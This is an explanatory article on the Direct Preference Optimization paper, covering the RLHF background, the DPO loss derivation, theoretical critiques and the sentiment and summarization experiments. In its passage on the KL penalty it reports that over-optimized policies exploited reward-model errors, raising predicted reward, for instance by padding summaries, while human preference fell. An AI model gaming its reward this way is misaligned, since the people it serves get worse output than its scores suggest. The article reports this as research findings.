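# The original Direct Preference Optimization paper: its derivation, its experiments and its comparison with PPO

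## Training a language model on human comparisons before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments of which of two responses is better. The usual procedure fits a separate model of human preferences and then runs reinforcement learning against that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) proposed replacing both steps with a classification loss on the language model itself, and reported results as good as or better than the usual procedure's on three text-generation tasks. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell, Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn, all at Stanford University, posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 29 May 2023, presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that year, and revised it in December 2023 and July 2024.

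The usual way to train a language model on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO shares most of RLHF's mathematics, including its assumption about how people choose and its training objective, so understanding RLHF first makes DPO easier to follow.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It produces the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. A model pretrained on large amounts of text imitates what people write, including their mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which a good assistant should recognize a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers about it.

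Comparisons are a convenient way to correct this, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues also found that people struggled to score individual responses consistently. Their 2019 OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describes the pipeline that the DPO paper reviews.

In a simplified example, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and only three responses are possible. Response A is a correct explanation of how air scatters sunlight, B is vague, and C is the claim that the sky reflects the sea.

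### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference policy

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to imitate good example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The training data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with example responses from hired labelers.

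All later training starts from the SFT model. A frozen copy of it also serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses actions. Here it is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Suppose that in the example the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so it answers correctly half the time.

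### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In the second stage the SFT model generates pairs of responses to each prompt, and labelers mark the one they prefer. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the dispreferred one $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues assume that these choices come from a hidden reward function $r^*(x,y)$, a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Nobody observes this number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links it to the choices that people make:

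$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. On the right, $r_1$ is $r^*(x,y_1)$, the hidden reward of the first response, $r_2$ is that of the second, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, a labeler prefers A to B with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. The gap between A and C is 2, which raises the probability to about 88%. Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

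The formula can be read as a description of noisy judgment. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a labeler who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Real labelers do disagree; those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

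A reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, that estimates the hidden reward. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

The gap $\Delta_\phi$ is the network's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If a labeler chose A over B and the network scores them 1 and 0, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. Equal scores would give 0.69, and reversed scores would give 1.31. Raising A's score further above B's lowers the loss when a labeler prefers A but raises it when a labeler prefers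 B, as 27% do. With enough votes on the pair, the average loss is lowest when A scores exactly 1 above B, which is the true gap.

In practice the estimate is rough. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields many pairs per prompt, across 33,000 prompts. Reward models trained on such data predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers who supplied it and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. This accuracy is good but leaves plenty of errors, which the next stage of training can exploit.

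### The objective with a KL penalty

From here on the reward model stands in for the labelers, since, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes, people cannot supply enough feedback before every training update. The third stage adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$, a trainable copy of the SFT model with parameters $\theta$, to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

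The first term is the average reward, over the training prompts, of responses that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence measures that distance as the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$; it is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of distance. For the three-response example, with a reward model that has recovered the true rewards:

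| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, the policy that shifts only partly toward A scores higher than the one that always answers A. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the penalty for distance from the reference model, so always answering A scores highest of the three policies.

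The penalty on distance is needed mainly because the reward model may be wrong about which answer is best. It was trained on responses from models near the SFT model, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's text grows less like those responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a range of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted reward stayed high, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, humans preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only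 62.6% of the time, so a policy could increase its reward by padding summaries.

The penalty is also larger for moving probability onto responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. It is 0.69β if all the probability moves onto A and 1.61β if it all moves onto C, so a reward model that mistakenly favored C would need a larger error to move the policy there. This gives some protection against reward model errors, but a large enough error could still move the policy to C.

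The other common reason for the KL penalty is to keep responses varied. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also discusses this collapse. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### What PPO requires

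Ordinary gradient training can't optimize this objective directly, because the reward depends on sampled text, and sampling a discrete token is not a differentiable step. RLHF therefore typically used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). On a language model, one round goes like this:

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
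2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the training code subtracts a KL penalty at each token, using the difference between the policy's and the reference policy's log-probabilities.
3. A value network predicts how much reward to expect, and the difference between actual and expected reward becomes the "advantage".
4. The policy's parameters change so as to make tokens with positive advantage likelier and tokens with negative advantage less likely. The value network then trains on the rewards that actually came in.

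At the start of training in the example, the average reward is 0.3 and the KL penalty is zero. If the value network predicts 0.3, the advantages are 0.7 for A, −0.3 for B and −1.3 for C. PPO makes B less likely, even though its reward is 0, because the policy's average reward is higher.

PPO also uses clipping to limit how far the policy moves in one update. It divides a token's new probability by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The KL penalty instead limits how far the policy ends up from the SFT model.

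The responses in step 1 are on-policy data, meaning that the model generates them as it trains. A fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand is offline data. Most RLHF uses both, fitting a reward model to offline comparisons and training the policy on fresh samples. Ziegler and colleagues also tried updating the comparisons during training, by sending samples from the improving policy to labelers and retraining the reward model. On Reddit summarization, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with only offline comparisons 71% of the time, but on the simpler style tasks the updates made no real difference. DPO uses only offline data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues suspect in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that this may limit exploration and hurt training.

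This training takes a lot of memory and time. PPO uses at least four networks (policy, reference, reward model and value network), according to *Efficient RLHF* (2023), and trains two of them at once. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory at about 40 bytes per model parameter, compared with 20 for DPO. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is roughly 280 gigabytes compared with 140. The policy must also generate responses token by token in every round, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls PPO's main bottleneck. DPO has no such step, so it takes about as much computation as SFT. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on the reinforcement learning stage for their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer. *Efficient RLHF*, written a few months after the DPO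 paper, skipped full PPO training because of its "extreme cost" and trained small add-on weights instead.

Training also required tuning. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target distance. Rafailov and colleagues point out that policy updates can be very noisy without a good baseline to subtract from the reward, and that a learned baseline can itself be hard to train. The value network provides this baseline. Stiennon and colleagues gave it its own parameters, because sharing them with the policy could damage the pretrained model early in training. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion parameters instead.

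People used RLHF despite its difficulty because it worked. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But in 2023, many groups with enough hardware and skill for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could not easily run RLHF. A loss that optimized the same objective with roughly the hardware and skill needed for SFT would have been attractive even if the resulting models were only about as good.

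### Win rate, temperature and best of N

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers a method's response to a baseline response to the same prompt. A rate of 50% means the method does as well as the baseline, so win rates against different baselines are not comparable. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model as the baseline, while Rafailov and colleagues used human-written summaries for one task and the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset for another. Length can also sway judges. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the rate at which judges preferred their models' summaries fell by about 5%.

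Sampling temperature controls how random a model's text generation is. The software divides the model's token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favors likely tokens, and at a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most likely one. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the reference policy's probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.66 without any training. Comparing methods at only one temperature can therefore favor the method that works best at that temperature.

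Best of N means sampling N responses from a model and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. With N = 2 in the example, the reference policy would return A 75% of the time and C only 4%. Best of N is a useful benchmark for PPO because it uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. It is a poor way to run a chatbot, though, because the model has to generate N responses to every query.

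## How the DPO loss follows and what the derivation assumes

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective. In principle the search is unnecessary, because a formula gives the optimal policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that fitting the reward to human comparisons also trains the policy.

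### Deriving the loss

1. Find the best policy for a given reward $r$. For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

   $$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

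Here $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is the partition function, which makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1 and does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   $$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

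   Here $\rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the optimal policy's probability of the response divided by the reference policy's.

3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

   $$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_1) - \beta\log\rho^*(y_2)\big)$$

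4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, and choose $\theta$ to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible. This means minimizing

   $$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

   where $\rho_\theta$ is the same ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$.

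The formula in Step 1 was already known, and Rafailov and colleagues credit four earlier works for it, the oldest being a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. It was hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which Step 3 removes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses that are 20 tokens long.

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the network's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference policy. The paper's PyTorch code computes the loss in five lines. The same cancellation works when labelers rank several responses, if their rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

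In the example with three answers about the blue sky, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, $Z$ is $0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2/e$, or about 1.733. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.784, B 0.173 and C 0.042. Its objective value is $\log Z$, about 0.55, slightly better than the 0.51 of the policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The implicit rewards are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is 0.55 below the true reward, so the implicit rewards of A and B still differ by 1, which matches labelers preferring A to B 73% of the time.

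### The gradient

Write $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the gap in implicit reward. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

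Training steps against the gradient, which pushes the preferred response up relative to the other one. The weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ sets the size of the push. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy and all implicit rewards are zero. It is 0.73 if the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by 1, 0.27 if it ranks the pair correctly by 1, and 0.05 if it is right by 3. (The paper's Appendix A.4 swaps the two responses at the start of this calculation and ends with the weight reversed, even in the July 2024 revision. The formula in the main text is correct.)

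This weight also makes training stop when the implicit rewards match the observed preferences. Suppose 73% of votes favor A and 27% favor B. When A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, each vote for A has a weight of 0.27 and each vote for B has a weight of 0.73, so the updates cancel. An unlikelihood baseline, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other without this weighting, produced meaningless text on harder tasks.

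### Theorem 1 and the argument about PPO

Rafailov and colleagues show that every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as a log-ratio of policies, the form DPO uses. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some $f(x)$, an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy, so using this form changes neither. Theorem 1 states that if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) > 0$ for every prompt and response, and β > 0, then every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A further proposition shows that there is only one. It is the original reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the 0.55 subtracted from each reward in the example.

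The same term explains why PPO's updates are noisy without a good baseline. At the optimum in the example, the reward minus the KL penalty is 0.55 for every response, so a baseline of 0.55 makes every advantage zero and the policy doesn't change. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response. These pushes cancel only on average, so a small batch moves the policy at random. Adding 10 to every reward would make the pushes about 19 times larger without changing the best policy. DPO needs no baseline because its loss contains only differences. But PPO normally has a value network to supply one, and the paper did not measure how noisy PPO's gradients were.

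### Near-certain preferences

The derivation assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that replacing comparisons with a numerical reward is an approximation. No set of rewards fits a group that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Near-certain preferences cause problems even without such cycles.

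Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference. A 73% preference means a gap of 1, 99% means 4.6, 99.9% means 6.9, and 100% means an infinite gap. If every recorded vote favors A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the policy's probability of B approaches zero. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that this happens whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy on that pair. A pair with only one label always looks unanimous, even if other annotators might disagree.

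Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which penalizes the squared distance between the implicit reward gap and 0.5. The gap settles at 0.5 when all the votes are for A, and at 0.23 when 73% are. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic test in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

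The best reply is that RLHF makes the same assumption, since its reward model trains on the same loss. But RLHF has an extra safeguard, because reward-model training stops while the reward gap between the two responses is still finite, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves. For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues trained their own reward model for three epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. In DPO, early stopping has to both keep the gap finite and limit how far the policy moves. The objection is therefore strongest when training runs for a long time on pairs with one label each.

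### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

Step 1 searches over all possible probability distributions. A real network can represent only some of them, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks, from the implicit rewards the network can represent, the one that best matches the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which comparisons were collected, even with unlimited data and labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

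Their example has three responses, here called D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. E, the best response, becomes more likely only if θ is negative. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. Labelers prefer D 73% of the time, and the implicit rewards of D and F differ by βθ, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β, which is positive and makes E less likely.

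At β = 10, for instance, θ is about 0.1 and the probabilities of D, E and F become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The policy gives the highest probability to D, the second-best response, and its average reward has fallen to 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to 2.02.

A language model with billions of parameters is much more flexible than this, so the example proves that the failure is possible without showing how common or large it is in practice. RLHF also has a second network that can fall short, the reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out who wins in each case, judging policies by the KL-penalized objective under the true reward:

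| What can be represented | Better method with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| True reward and optimal policy | Tie: both reach the optimum |
| True reward only | RLHF, or a tie |
| Optimal policy only | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither | Either; a tie if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards |

It isn't clear which row describes real systems. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, so it might be the weak point, but it could still be good enough if judging an answer is easier than writing one. For the case in the second row, Shi and colleagues also found that collecting fresh comparisons during DPO training does not always close the gap.

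### Responses missing from the data

Theorem 1 requires the reference policy to give every response some probability. The comparisons also have to cover the responses that matter, since otherwise many policies fit them equally well. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) base their main theoretical objection in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* on this second requirement. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy RLHF can produce by fitting a reward model and fully optimizing against it also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss.

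The first half follows from the derivation, because the two losses have the same minimum. They prove the second half with a counterexample that has three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes it. RLHF can't produce that policy, because $\pi^*$ multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, which leaves the third response at 0.

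The counterexample depends on that zero, which Theorem 1 excludes. A language model's softmax output layer also gives every token a nonzero probability. Without the zero, the second half of the theorem fails. The implicit reward of any policy that minimizes the DPO loss also minimizes the reward-model loss, and the optimal policy for that reward is that same policy. If the reward model can represent any reward, RLHF and DPO can therefore reach exactly the same policies.

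The coverage problem remains, but it affects both methods. Suppose that labelers compare only A and B in the blue-sky example, again preferring A 73% of the time. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's at about 4.5 but doesn't constrain C's. A policy with probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042 for A, B and C minimizes the loss, but so does one with 0.082, 0.018 and 0.9, which gives the wrong answer, C, 90% of the time. The same ambiguity affects a reward model, since no comparison affects its score for C. If it scored C at 4.3, full optimization would produce the same bad policy.

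The two methods fill the gap differently. In RLHF, the reward model gives C a score by generalizing. PPO then samples from the policy, so if C becomes common, it gets sampled and the KL penalty applies to it directly. If the reward model scores C at 0, C ends up with a probability of about 0.11. DPO never samples C, so C's probability depends on side effects of training on A and B. Xu and colleagues name narrow data coverage as the root cause, and note that PPO can also train on prompts without labels. In their toy experiment, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. This is a good reason to expect the two algorithms to behave differently, but it doesn't show that their optima differ.

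### A reference policy that prefers the worse response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation has a hidden assumption. They say that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This condition holds exactly when the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other response. It fails if the reference policy makes the other response sufficiently more likely than the preferred one.

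DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even when this condition fails. In one example, the rewards are still 1, 0 and −1 and β is still 1, but the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.1, B 0.7 and C 0.2. For A and B, the left side of the condition is −1.95 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The RLHF-optimal policy gives A 0.26, B 0.67 and C 0.07, so B is still more likely than A. Under this policy, the implicit rewards of A and B differ by exactly 1, the difference that minimizes the DPO loss. None of the four steps of the derivation requires the optimal policy to give $y_w$ a higher probability than $y_l$.

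So the condition describes a weakness of the shared objective, whose KL penalty can keep a policy close to a bad reference policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the worse response in these cases, but they call that its optimal trade-off and treat the same outcome under DPO as a failure. They add that DPO keeps increasing the gap relative to the reference policy. This happens when labels are unanimous, as it does when preferences are near-certain, but the increase then pushes the policy toward the preferred response. They also say that DPO's gradient is small when the reference policy is badly wrong, but the gradient's weight starts at 0.5 whatever the reference policy prefers. Their method adds a constraint to the objective, so it has a different optimum.

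Even so, a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the better answer. In the example, the loss on a vote for A is 0.31, yet the policy is 2.6 times as likely to answer B. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy already ranks a pair correctly, a loss of 0.6 or less on that pair guarantees that the trained model does too. Otherwise the loss has to be lower, by an amount that depends on β and on how wrong the reference policy is. Better supervised fine-tuning or a smaller β would help. In the example, any β below about 0.51 makes A the more likely answer.

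### Equal optima and unequal results

The derivation proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy if choices follow Bradley–Terry, the networks are expressive enough, and the reference policy and data cover the relevant responses. It does not prove that they produce equally good models from a limited number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which both methods have the same optimum but need different amounts of data. The true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, because expressing the reward through a policy can hide the fact that few features matter. A reward learner restricted to $k$ features has an error of about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second error is roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

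This advantage comes from telling the reward learner to look for a few features. Ordinary reward-model training does not do this, so the factor of 14 is weak evidence about real systems. PPO also adds errors through sampling noise and an imperfect value network, which DPO avoids. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which method does better on a given model and dataset.

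## What the paper tested and what it found

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: steering film reviews toward positive sentiment, summarizing Reddit posts, and replying to a single message in a dialogue. In every version of the abstract they reported that DPO works as well as existing methods or better. The more specific comparison with RLHF changed between versions:

| Version of the abstract | Sentiment | Summarization | Single-turn dialogue |
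|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint (May 2023) and NeurIPS | Exceeds RLHF | Improves quality | Improves quality |
| ICML workshop (2023) | Matches or exceeds RLHF | Matches or exceeds RLHF | No claim |
| Latest preprint | Exceeds PPO-based RLHF | Matches or improves quality | Matches or improves quality |

Rafailov and colleagues were most cautious in their abstract for the workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. In December 2023 they softened the preprint's claims about summarization and dialogue, but the experiments and numbers match those in the NeurIPS text. They also replaced "RLHF" with "PPO-based RLHF", which is more accurate because DPO optimizes RLHF's objective too.

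The paper compared DPO with PPO differently on each task. On film reviews, DPO earned more reward at the same distance from the reference policy, and on summaries it had a higher win rate. For dialogue, the paper had no PPO run of its own and compared DPO with a substitute.

### Film reviews

The policy was GPT-2-large, a small model even in 2023. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review, and the policy had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the reward could be measured exactly, whereas RLHF normally has to estimate it.

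After supervised fine-tuning on IMDb reviews, the model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 prefixes. Each set of four forms six pairs, giving 150,000 pairs. In each pair, the completion that the classifier rated more positive became the preferred one.

The authors compared DPO with these methods:

- **Preferred-FT** trains the model to imitate the preferred completions and ignores the others.
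- **Unlikelihood** drops DPO's weighting and uses a coefficient α to set how strongly it lowers the probability of the other completion.
- **PPO** uses a reward model trained on the pairs.
- **PPO-GT** ("ground truth") uses the classifier's own score as the reward.

The researchers ran two versions of PPO-GT, one with a library's standard settings and one with normalized rewards and further tuning. They made the same improvements to ordinary PPO, so they put some work into the PPO baseline, at least on this task.

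A policy can usually gain reward by moving further from the reference policy, so comparing rewards alone would be misleading. The experiment therefore used 22 training runs with different settings. The DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, the PPO runs used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the unlikelihood runs used α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The Preferred-FT runs differed only in random seed. Every 100 training steps, the policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy were measured. A method's reward–KL frontier is the highest reward it reached at each KL divergence. DPO's frontier lay above those of both PPO and PPO-GT.

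The result for PPO-GT is the most informative one in the paper, because it rules out missing information as the explanation. For any given β, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the true reward has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. If another policy had the same KL divergence and a higher average reward, it would score higher on the KL-penalized objective, and $\pi^*$ would not be optimal. In the blue-sky example with β = 1, $\pi^*$ has a KL divergence of 0.19 and an average reward of 0.74, which is the maximum at that divergence.

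PPO-GT uses the exact reward to search for policies with the highest possible reward at each distance from the reference model. DPO had only the classifier's rankings, which contain less information, but still found policies with more reward at the same distance. PPO-GT must therefore have missed this maximum because of its optimization, which includes noisy gradients, the value network, the number of samples and the choice of settings. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't show whether PPO would fall short with other settings or a larger model, which Xu and colleagues examined with new PPO runs.

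The preference labels were also unusually free of noise. The completion with the higher classifier score always won, even when the scores were 0.51 and 0.50. If those scores are the rewards, the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes predicts that a completion scoring 0.9 beats one scoring 0.6 only 57% of the time.

With labels like these, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, so its policies were not converging on the RLHF optimum for the classifier's score. The frontier comparison is still fair, because it uses only the true reward each policy achieved and its measured distance. But the experiment didn't test how well DPO works when labelers disagree or make mistakes. Ordinary PPO's reward model was trained on the same clean labels, so the labels didn't obviously favor DPO over that baseline.

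### Reddit summaries

The second task used human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The prompts were posts from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The labelers had compared summaries from a different SFT model trained in a similar way, so DPO's data did not come from its own reference policy.

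Rafailov and colleagues did little tuning of DPO. Their default settings were β = 0.1, a batch size of 64, and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. For summarization they changed only β, to 0.5. They said they had not meaningfully tuned β, so the results might underestimate DPO. The appendices detail the PPO set-up for film reviews but not for summarization, so it is hard to tell how good the summarization baseline was.

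The summarization task had no true reward to measure, so the DPO paper used win rates. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compared each method's summary with the human-written one for the same post. It received the two summaries in random order, wrote a one-sentence comparison, and then chose between them. The paper tested sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.

At temperature 0, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's best win rate was about 57%. DPO's best result was also higher than the best-of-N baseline's. Preferred-FT did not improve much on the SFT model.

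The four-point lead is small, and the paper does not report how many posts it used. Distinguishing a gap of that size from chance would take about 1,200 posts per method, assuming the two sets of judgments are independent.

Temperature made a bigger difference. As it rose, PPO's win rate could fall to the level of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. PPO did best at temperature 0, even though the RLHF objective it was trained on scores responses sampled at temperature 1. However, the paper does not report KL divergences for this task. If the PPO policy had stayed closer to the SFT model than the DPO policy did, its samples at temperature 1 would look more like the SFT model's. The summarization results therefore can't confirm the frontier result from the film reviews.

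The authors also tried the same two policies on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with no further training. GPT-4 again compared the summaries with human-written ones:

| Win rate on news articles | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

Both methods lost most of the comparisons, but DPO's win rate was ten percentage points higher. PPO did worse even though it had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which might have helped it on new material. Rafailov and colleagues made the modest claim that this was initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO.

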